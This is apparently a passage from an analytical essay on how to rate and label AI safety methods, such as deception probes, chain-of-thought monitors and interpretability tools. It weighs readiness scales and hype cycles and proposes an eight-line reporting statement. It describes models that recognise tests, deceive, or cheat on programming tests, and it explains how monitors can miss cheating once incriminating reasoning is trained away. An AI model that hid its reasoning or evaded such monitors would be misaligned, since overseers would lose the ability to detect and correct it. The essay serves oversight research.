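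The researchers then tried ten probes, 22 measures from the Jacobian lens and several versions of an activation oracle. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear. They had built these tools on the original Qwen model and applied them to the retrained one. The tools may have been poor at detecting awareness from the start, or the retraining may have moved the signal. The result suggests that a tool built on one version of a model needs to be checked on a new version before its readings are trusted.

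### Repeating a recipe instead of reusing a part

Developers can run a training method again from the beginning on a new model, so the method does not have to match that model's internal layout. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides evidence about such methods. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

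Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The rules barred agents from training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

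For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. The gains persisted when the researchers repeated the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce results that generalised. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures those ideas covered. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

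The gains on larger models suggest that a recipe can keep more of its rating than a frozen part. But most of the larger models were still small by commercial standards, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

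### Assessments that finish after the next release

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Over *t* months, it grows by a factor of

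2^(*t*/3.6)

which is about 1.8 over three months, 3.2 over six and 10 over a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons themselves were less certain.

A thorough outside assessment can take much of that time. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR staff spent "the last few months" investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. They weren't assessing whether a safety method was ready, but their work gives an idea of how long an investigation with deep access takes. If an assessment takes three months and a new model arrives every three months, each rating describes a model the company is about to replace.

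Outsiders may not be able to save time by reusing the evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

However, the doubling time describes what models can do, and a more capable model does not necessarily have a different internal layout. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that some small models trained only by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models. Commercial training runs are far larger and may change the activations more. Rapid growth in capability is a reason to recheck whether a model can recognise a test or evade a monitor, but a weaker reason to assume that every probe has stopped working.

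### How far a rating should fall

Some researchers would treat a rating as expired once the model changes. Browne and Bailey warn that a system ready at deployment can become "un-ready" after retraining, and Duan wants any fine-tuning to trigger a new validation by default. Others hope that a method can rely on something that stays stable across models. Bakker and Louizos draw on the hypothesis that capable models come to organise information in similar ways, which would let a good monitor keep working after the model it was built for is replaced.

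For frozen probes, the evidence favours letting a rating expire by default when the model changes. Retesting is a small burden compared with the harm of trusting a probe that no longer works, and nobody can yet predict which probes will survive. There is better support for hoping that a recipe's rating will remain valid. Under NASA's criteria, these results suggest that a probe proven at level 9 might start at 7 after quantization (subject to a quick check), at 5 after fine-tuning, and at 4 or lower on a separately trained model. These starting levels are provisional, and NASA has not endorsed them.

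Gartner's hype cycle has no equivalent step. A technology's position depends on expectations and adoption, which a new model doesn't change until people notice a problem. If deception monitors had reached the plateau and then failed on the next generation of models, they would stay on the plateau until people detected the failure. Even a "phoenix", which goes through the cycle repeatedly, starts again because enthusiasm returns, not because its environment has changed.

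An experiment could replace the provisional levels with measured ones. Independent testers would take perhaps 20 methods that had met fixed requirements on one model, and record their thresholds and error rates. They would then make one change at a time: quantization, fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, a larger model, a separately trained model or a new set of tools. Each kind of change would need to be tested on several models, because the results above vary so much between models. The testers would plant misbehaviour using several training methods, and include real incidents found by other means.

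Evaluators would run each method on the new model twice, once unchanged and once after rebuilding it for that model with the original recipe. About 200 planted failures per model would usually be enough to distinguish a method that catches 90 percent from one that catches 80 percent. Measuring false alarms would take many more ordinary transcripts.

If unchanged methods nearly always met their requirements after a given kind of model change, a fall to level 7 and a quick check would be enough. If methods met their requirements only after developers repeated the recipe, the old part should fall to level 4 until somebody rebuilt and tested it. If repeating the recipe often failed too, the method should fall to level 3 or below, because researchers would have to show again that its central idea works on the new model.

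## Which labels mislead, and how to say whether a method is usable

A label can mislead even when the rating is up to date, because few readers look up the criterion behind it and most interpret the label by the ordinary meaning of its words and the decision they have to make. A policymaker wants to know whether a problem is under control, an engineer whether to build on a method, and a funder whether more money would help. The table compares the criteria for seven common labels with guesses, not based on a survey, about what each reader is likely to infer.

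| Label | What the criterion requires | A policymaker may infer | An engineer may infer | A funder may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | TRL 3: experiments on separate parts confirm the key predictions | The problem can be solved | Only scaling up remains | The risky research is over |
| Validated | TRL 4 or 5: the parts work together as predicted, in a laboratory or a relevant environment | It gives correct answers | It is safe to build on | Outsiders have confirmed it |
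| Demonstrated in a relevant environment | TRL 6: a prototype works on realistic problems at full scale | It works in the real world | It will work on my model | Only product development remains |
| Deployed | Only that somebody uses it; TRL 9 also requires successful operation | It protects the public | Others have fixed the faults | It needs no more research |
| Peak | Expectations are at their highest | A breakthrough is near | It is hype, so wait | Others are already paying |
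| Trough | Interest has waned after disappointing trials | It failed | Use something else | Stop paying |
| Plateau | Mainstream adoption, with widely accepted benefits | The law could require it | It is the safe default | The problem is solved |

These inferences fail for at least one safety method under each label. NASA and Gartner have not rated the methods below, so the labels given here are based on their published criteria.

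### Readiness labels that promise too much

A demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, fits the label "proof of concept". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, an advocacy site about the dangers of AI, describes it. Transluce built a tool that describes what each position in a model's activations responds to. When the researchers asked a small Llama model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, it chose 9.11. Some of the most active positions were linked to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the positions for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

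One corrected answer does not show how often the tool finds the cause of a mistake, or whether it could find something a model was hiding. The label may therefore mislead an engineer into thinking that only scaling up remains. Eliezer Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but points out that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. The label is also ambiguous, since it means level 3 on NASA's scale and level 4 on Lavin and colleagues' scale.

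Debate counts as "validated" at level 4 because its parts have worked together in laboratories. A policymaker may take the word to mean that debate helps people judge technical questions beyond their ability, but the experiments have not reliably shown this.

The label "demonstrated in a relevant environment" leaves unclear what the environment is relevant to. A probe that detects personal data could receive this label on one company's model, then lose much of its accuracy when the company fine-tunes that model, as some of Duan's probes did. An engineer using a different model at another company has even less reason to rely on the label.

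"Deployed" is the weakest of the four labels, because a company can deploy a method that doesn't work. OpenAI has used chain-of-thought monitoring to assess its models on realistic conversations, but the method depends on future models continuing to write readable reasoning. According to Futurism's *Black Boxed In*, Bowen Baker, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, warned that such reasoning "could go away in a few years" without more attention. A funder who sees only the label might wrongly assume that the method needs no more research.

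### Hype labels that lead readers to give up

Readiness labels mostly encourage people to trust a method too much. "Peak" and "trough" can also make them ignore one that works.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin described "enormous hype" around mechanistic interpretability when introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. A cautious engineer who knows Gartner's advice might therefore put off trying anything from the field. That would rule out DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent, which is much less ambitious than some other work under the same label and ranked prompts almost perfectly on unfamiliar data.

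Sparse autoencoders show how the label "trough" can mislead. It was applied to the whole method, even though the negative results behind it were about particular tasks. A funder who took it to mean "useless" in 2025 would have abandoned a method that Anthropic used the following year to investigate a model before release.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, recommends going "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole areas, partly because fashions in AI change quickly. Reinforcement learning went from "deeply unfashionable" to the field's most fashionable topic in 2022. Developers commonly use it to train models on human feedback, so a funder who avoided unfashionable research before 2022 would have missed a technique that nearly every AI company now uses.

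Human feedback has since reached the plateau, where people are likely to trust a method too much. A policymaker might require it by law as a safety measure because every serious company already uses it. Such a law would change little, and it might give the public false confidence, because wide use is weak evidence that the method keeps models honest.

### "Solved": what investors told governments

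The best-documented misleading label in this field is "solved", which comes from neither scale. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used it in a statement submitted to a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) argued against restricting open-source AI. Advocates of safety rules often point out that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can explain. Casado replied that recent advances "have now solved this problem" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

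The firm had made nearly the same claim to the US President earlier in 2023 and later repeated it to the UK Parliament. If Anyone Builds It quotes the text's claim that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Neither this passage nor Casado's statement names an advance, a model or a test.

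Researchers who work on the problem rejected the claim. Nanda said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that no reasonable misinterpretation could explain it. Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work. Carmack called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread it. Casado conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. According to the site, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

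The claim does not seem to have resolved the question in the Senate. The Senate's later *Roadmap for AI Policy*, quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, still raised the concern that companies with black-box systems might not be complying with existing laws.

Researchers disagree about whether AI laboratories share the blame. In May 2024, a critic of Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet argued that the company had oversold its interpretability results, which seemed to have contributed to the investors' claim. Others replied that Anthropic had said clearly how much work remained, so the investors were responsible for their own statement. The response was that this was fair, but that broad phrases, such as Anthropic's statement that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", still encourage the misconception. Researchers should therefore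 word their results so that others cannot easily misuse them.

Part of the criticism is wrong because Anthropic published the Claude 3 Sonnet results months after the letter to the President and the Senate statement, so the results cannot have caused either. Its October 2023 paper could have, but that paper described a small one-layer model. Under NASA's software descriptions, it supports about level 3 for finding features that people can name, and no level for explaining a commercial model. Without evidence of what the investors had read, Anthropic's influence remains a guess. Adding "in a one-layer model" to a headline takes only four words, so the advice about wording is still sound.

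Interpretability researchers make optimistic claims to governments too. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government, describes human understanding of superhuman AI as "achievable". It argues that people can always examine the inside of an AI system, which they cannot do with a cleverer human opponent. Unlike "solved", "achievable" is a forecast, so it does not misreport what researchers have already done. But being able to inspect every number in a model does not guarantee that anyone will understand those numbers.

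Pessimists also give figures that aren't based on measurements. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. The book presents this as a guess, but a policymaker could not check it any more easily than Casado's "solved".

### A published rating without a test record

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Toolchains*, the technology research institute Envisioning gives these tools a technology readiness level of 3 out of 9, an impact score of 5 out of 5 and an investment score of 3 out of 5. According to the accompanying text, some tools can already analyse smaller models, but current tools only partly explain how models work.

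The page lists no tests, assessor or date for the rating, so a sceptic cannot check it. It also covers tools for inspecting, visualizing and editing models, without specifying which of these functions the level 3 rating refers to. Level 3 is plausible for detecting deception with sparse autoencoders, but by the same criteria, using them to find nameable features had reached about level 6 by late 2026. A funder might read the scores as "important, early and underfunded", which may be right, but the page offers no evidence for it, and its level is not a substantive assessment of any particular method.

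### Rating each use separately

Research on AI hardware offers a neater model. Some proposals for governing AI rely on monitoring or restricting the chips that train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms by whether they monitor computing, verify a claim about it or enforce a rule. It also assigns each mechanism to one of four tiers adapted from readiness levels: "currently deployable" (TRL 7–9), "near-term" (4–6), "requires R&D" (2–3) and "speculative" (1).

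If a mechanism is ready for one use but not for another, Ansari gives it two ratings.

| Mechanism | Easier use | Harder use |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying what chips are doing | With a cooperative cloud provider: currently deployable | Against customers who disguise their work: near-term |
| Monitoring power consumption | Spotting large-scale computing: currently deployable | Telling AI training from other work: near-term |
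| Tracking where chips are | By software that times signals: near-term | By tamper-resistant hardware: requires R&D |
| Licensing large training runs | By reports to a regulator: currently deployable | By controls built into the chip: requires R&D |

The first row is the most useful for AI safety. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. A single rating would either hide that weakness or make the classifier seem useless to a regulator whose cloud providers cooperate. For the same reason, a probe could have two ratings, one for users who don't try to avoid detection and one for a model that does.

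The tiers also have weaknesses. Ansari based them on published literature, not new tests, and used the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The top tier accepts "functional prototypes", whereas NASA's level 7 requires a demonstration in the operational environment. A method can be "currently deployable" without being usable. Ansari points out that no published study has measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training, and a regulator would need that figure before accusing anyone.

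Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less optimistic, concluding that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research first. Much of the difference comes from their assumption that the opponent is a well-resourced state trying to cheat. They expect classification from power use and similar signals to be difficult against such a state.

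They also observe that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre and count the chips don't need a chip that reports its own location. A company might be able to manage with an immature deception probe if staff can read every transcript from a small trial. Whether a method is usable therefore depends partly on what else is available, which neither tiers nor readiness levels record.

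### Grading the claim instead of the tool

In 2021, James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed a scale for findings in *Nature*. The Confidence of Life Detection scale is meant to help people report possible signs of life without raising false hopes. In 1996, for example, NASA researchers announced what looked like microscopic fossils in a Martian meteorite, and President Clinton made a public statement about it. Other scientists later found that non-living processes could explain the features.

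Its seven steps grade the evidence for a claim. The right-hand column below adapts them to the claim that a probe detects deception, a use that Green and colleagues did not propose.

| Step | For life beyond Earth | For a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect a possible signal | It scores deceptive answers higher than honest ones |
| 2 | Rule out contamination | The two sets of examples do not differ by accident |
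| 3 | Make sure biology is possible | The model knew the truth, so it could have deceived |
| 4 | Rule out non-biology | Fiction and honest mistakes do not trigger the probe |
| 5 | Find an additional independent signal | A different kind of test picks out the same answers |
| 6 | Rule out other hypotheses | No shared flaw explains why the two tests agree |
| 7 | Independent confirmation | Another team confirms the finding on new cases |

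In September 2025, NASA applied the scale to a rock that its Perseverance rover had found on Mars. The rock contained organic carbon and minerals that microbes often help to form on Earth. NASA placed the finding on the lowest steps because it had not ruled out explanations without life. The rover's instruments, however, had been working on Mars for years, which fits TRL 9. Since a proven tool can produce a weak finding, an AI company that reported only its probe's readiness level would leave out how strong the probe's evidence is.

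The steps also reveal problems that a readiness level can miss. For example, a probe that had learned to detect the stray question marks in DeepMind's harmless prompts could have performed as its designers predicted but would have failed step 2.

Adrian Lenardic and colleagues called the life-detection scale inapt and easily abused. They blamed exaggerated language, which a number cannot correct. Peter Vickers and colleagues raised the deeper objection that scientists cannot rule out explanations they have not thought of. Step 4 for a probe has the same problem, since testers can only try the false triggers they think of. Green and colleagues replied that the scale was a starting point. For AI, its main use would be to show which alternative explanations someone has tested.

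### A short statement

A developer could report what a reader needs in eight lines, without assigning a readiness level. These lines describe one method, whereas a full safety case would argue that a whole system is safe. The table fills them in for DeepMind's harmful-intent probe and for the chain-of-thought monitor that Baker and colleagues tested at OpenAI.

| Line | Harmful-intent probe | Chain-of-thought monitor |
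|---|---|---|
| Claim | Picks out prompts with harmful intent for staff to review | Spots systematic cheating on programming tests |
| Model | Gemma 2 9B | A reasoning model in training, with GPT-4o as the monitor |
| Test conditions | In the laboratory, on 3,850 prompts from datasets not used in training | During training on programming tasks, with the reasoning visible |
| Error rates | AUROC 0.999; measure false alarms on ordinary traffic before use | Caught 95% of the most systematic cheats; measure false alarms before use |
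| Simple baseline | Beat a detector using about 20 autoencoder features; compare with counting words before use | 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions |
| Known failures | Similar probes on other small models often lost accuracy after fine-tuning | Can miss cheating if training has penalized incriminating reasoning |
| Date | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| Retest trigger | Any fine-tuning, a new model or a new kind of prompt | A new model, or any training that rewards or penalizes the reasoning |

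The entries listing work still needed are as informative as the results. They show a manager that neither method should trigger an automatic penalty until someone has measured its false alarms. The last line keeps the table from serving as a general endorsement, because an AI company planning to use either method on a model released in late 2026 would have to retest the method first. Nanda told Wiblin that the ability to read a model's thoughts is "very fragile", so the monitor's trigger for retesting has to include changes in training that may seem unrelated to monitoring.

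Casado could have filled in the claim and the date, but his statement contained nothing for the other six lines. A Senate aide could have noticed that without understanding neural networks.

These statements take more work to produce and read than a level does. Somebody has to measure the false-alarm rate on a large body of ordinary traffic and update the statement whenever a trigger occurs. A funder with 50 proposals cannot sort them by eight lines of text, and two methods are directly comparable only if they were tested in the same way for the same claim. Developers may also have good reason to withhold some known failures, because a detailed list could help people evade the method. They could give the line on known failures to an independent assessor and publish only that they had done so.

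The form also doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy test or a weak baseline, but it does make the choice visible. A funder could still use readiness levels for a first sort of proposals and request the full statement only for those that remain. An engineer about to rely on one probe only has to read one statement, which takes about a minute.
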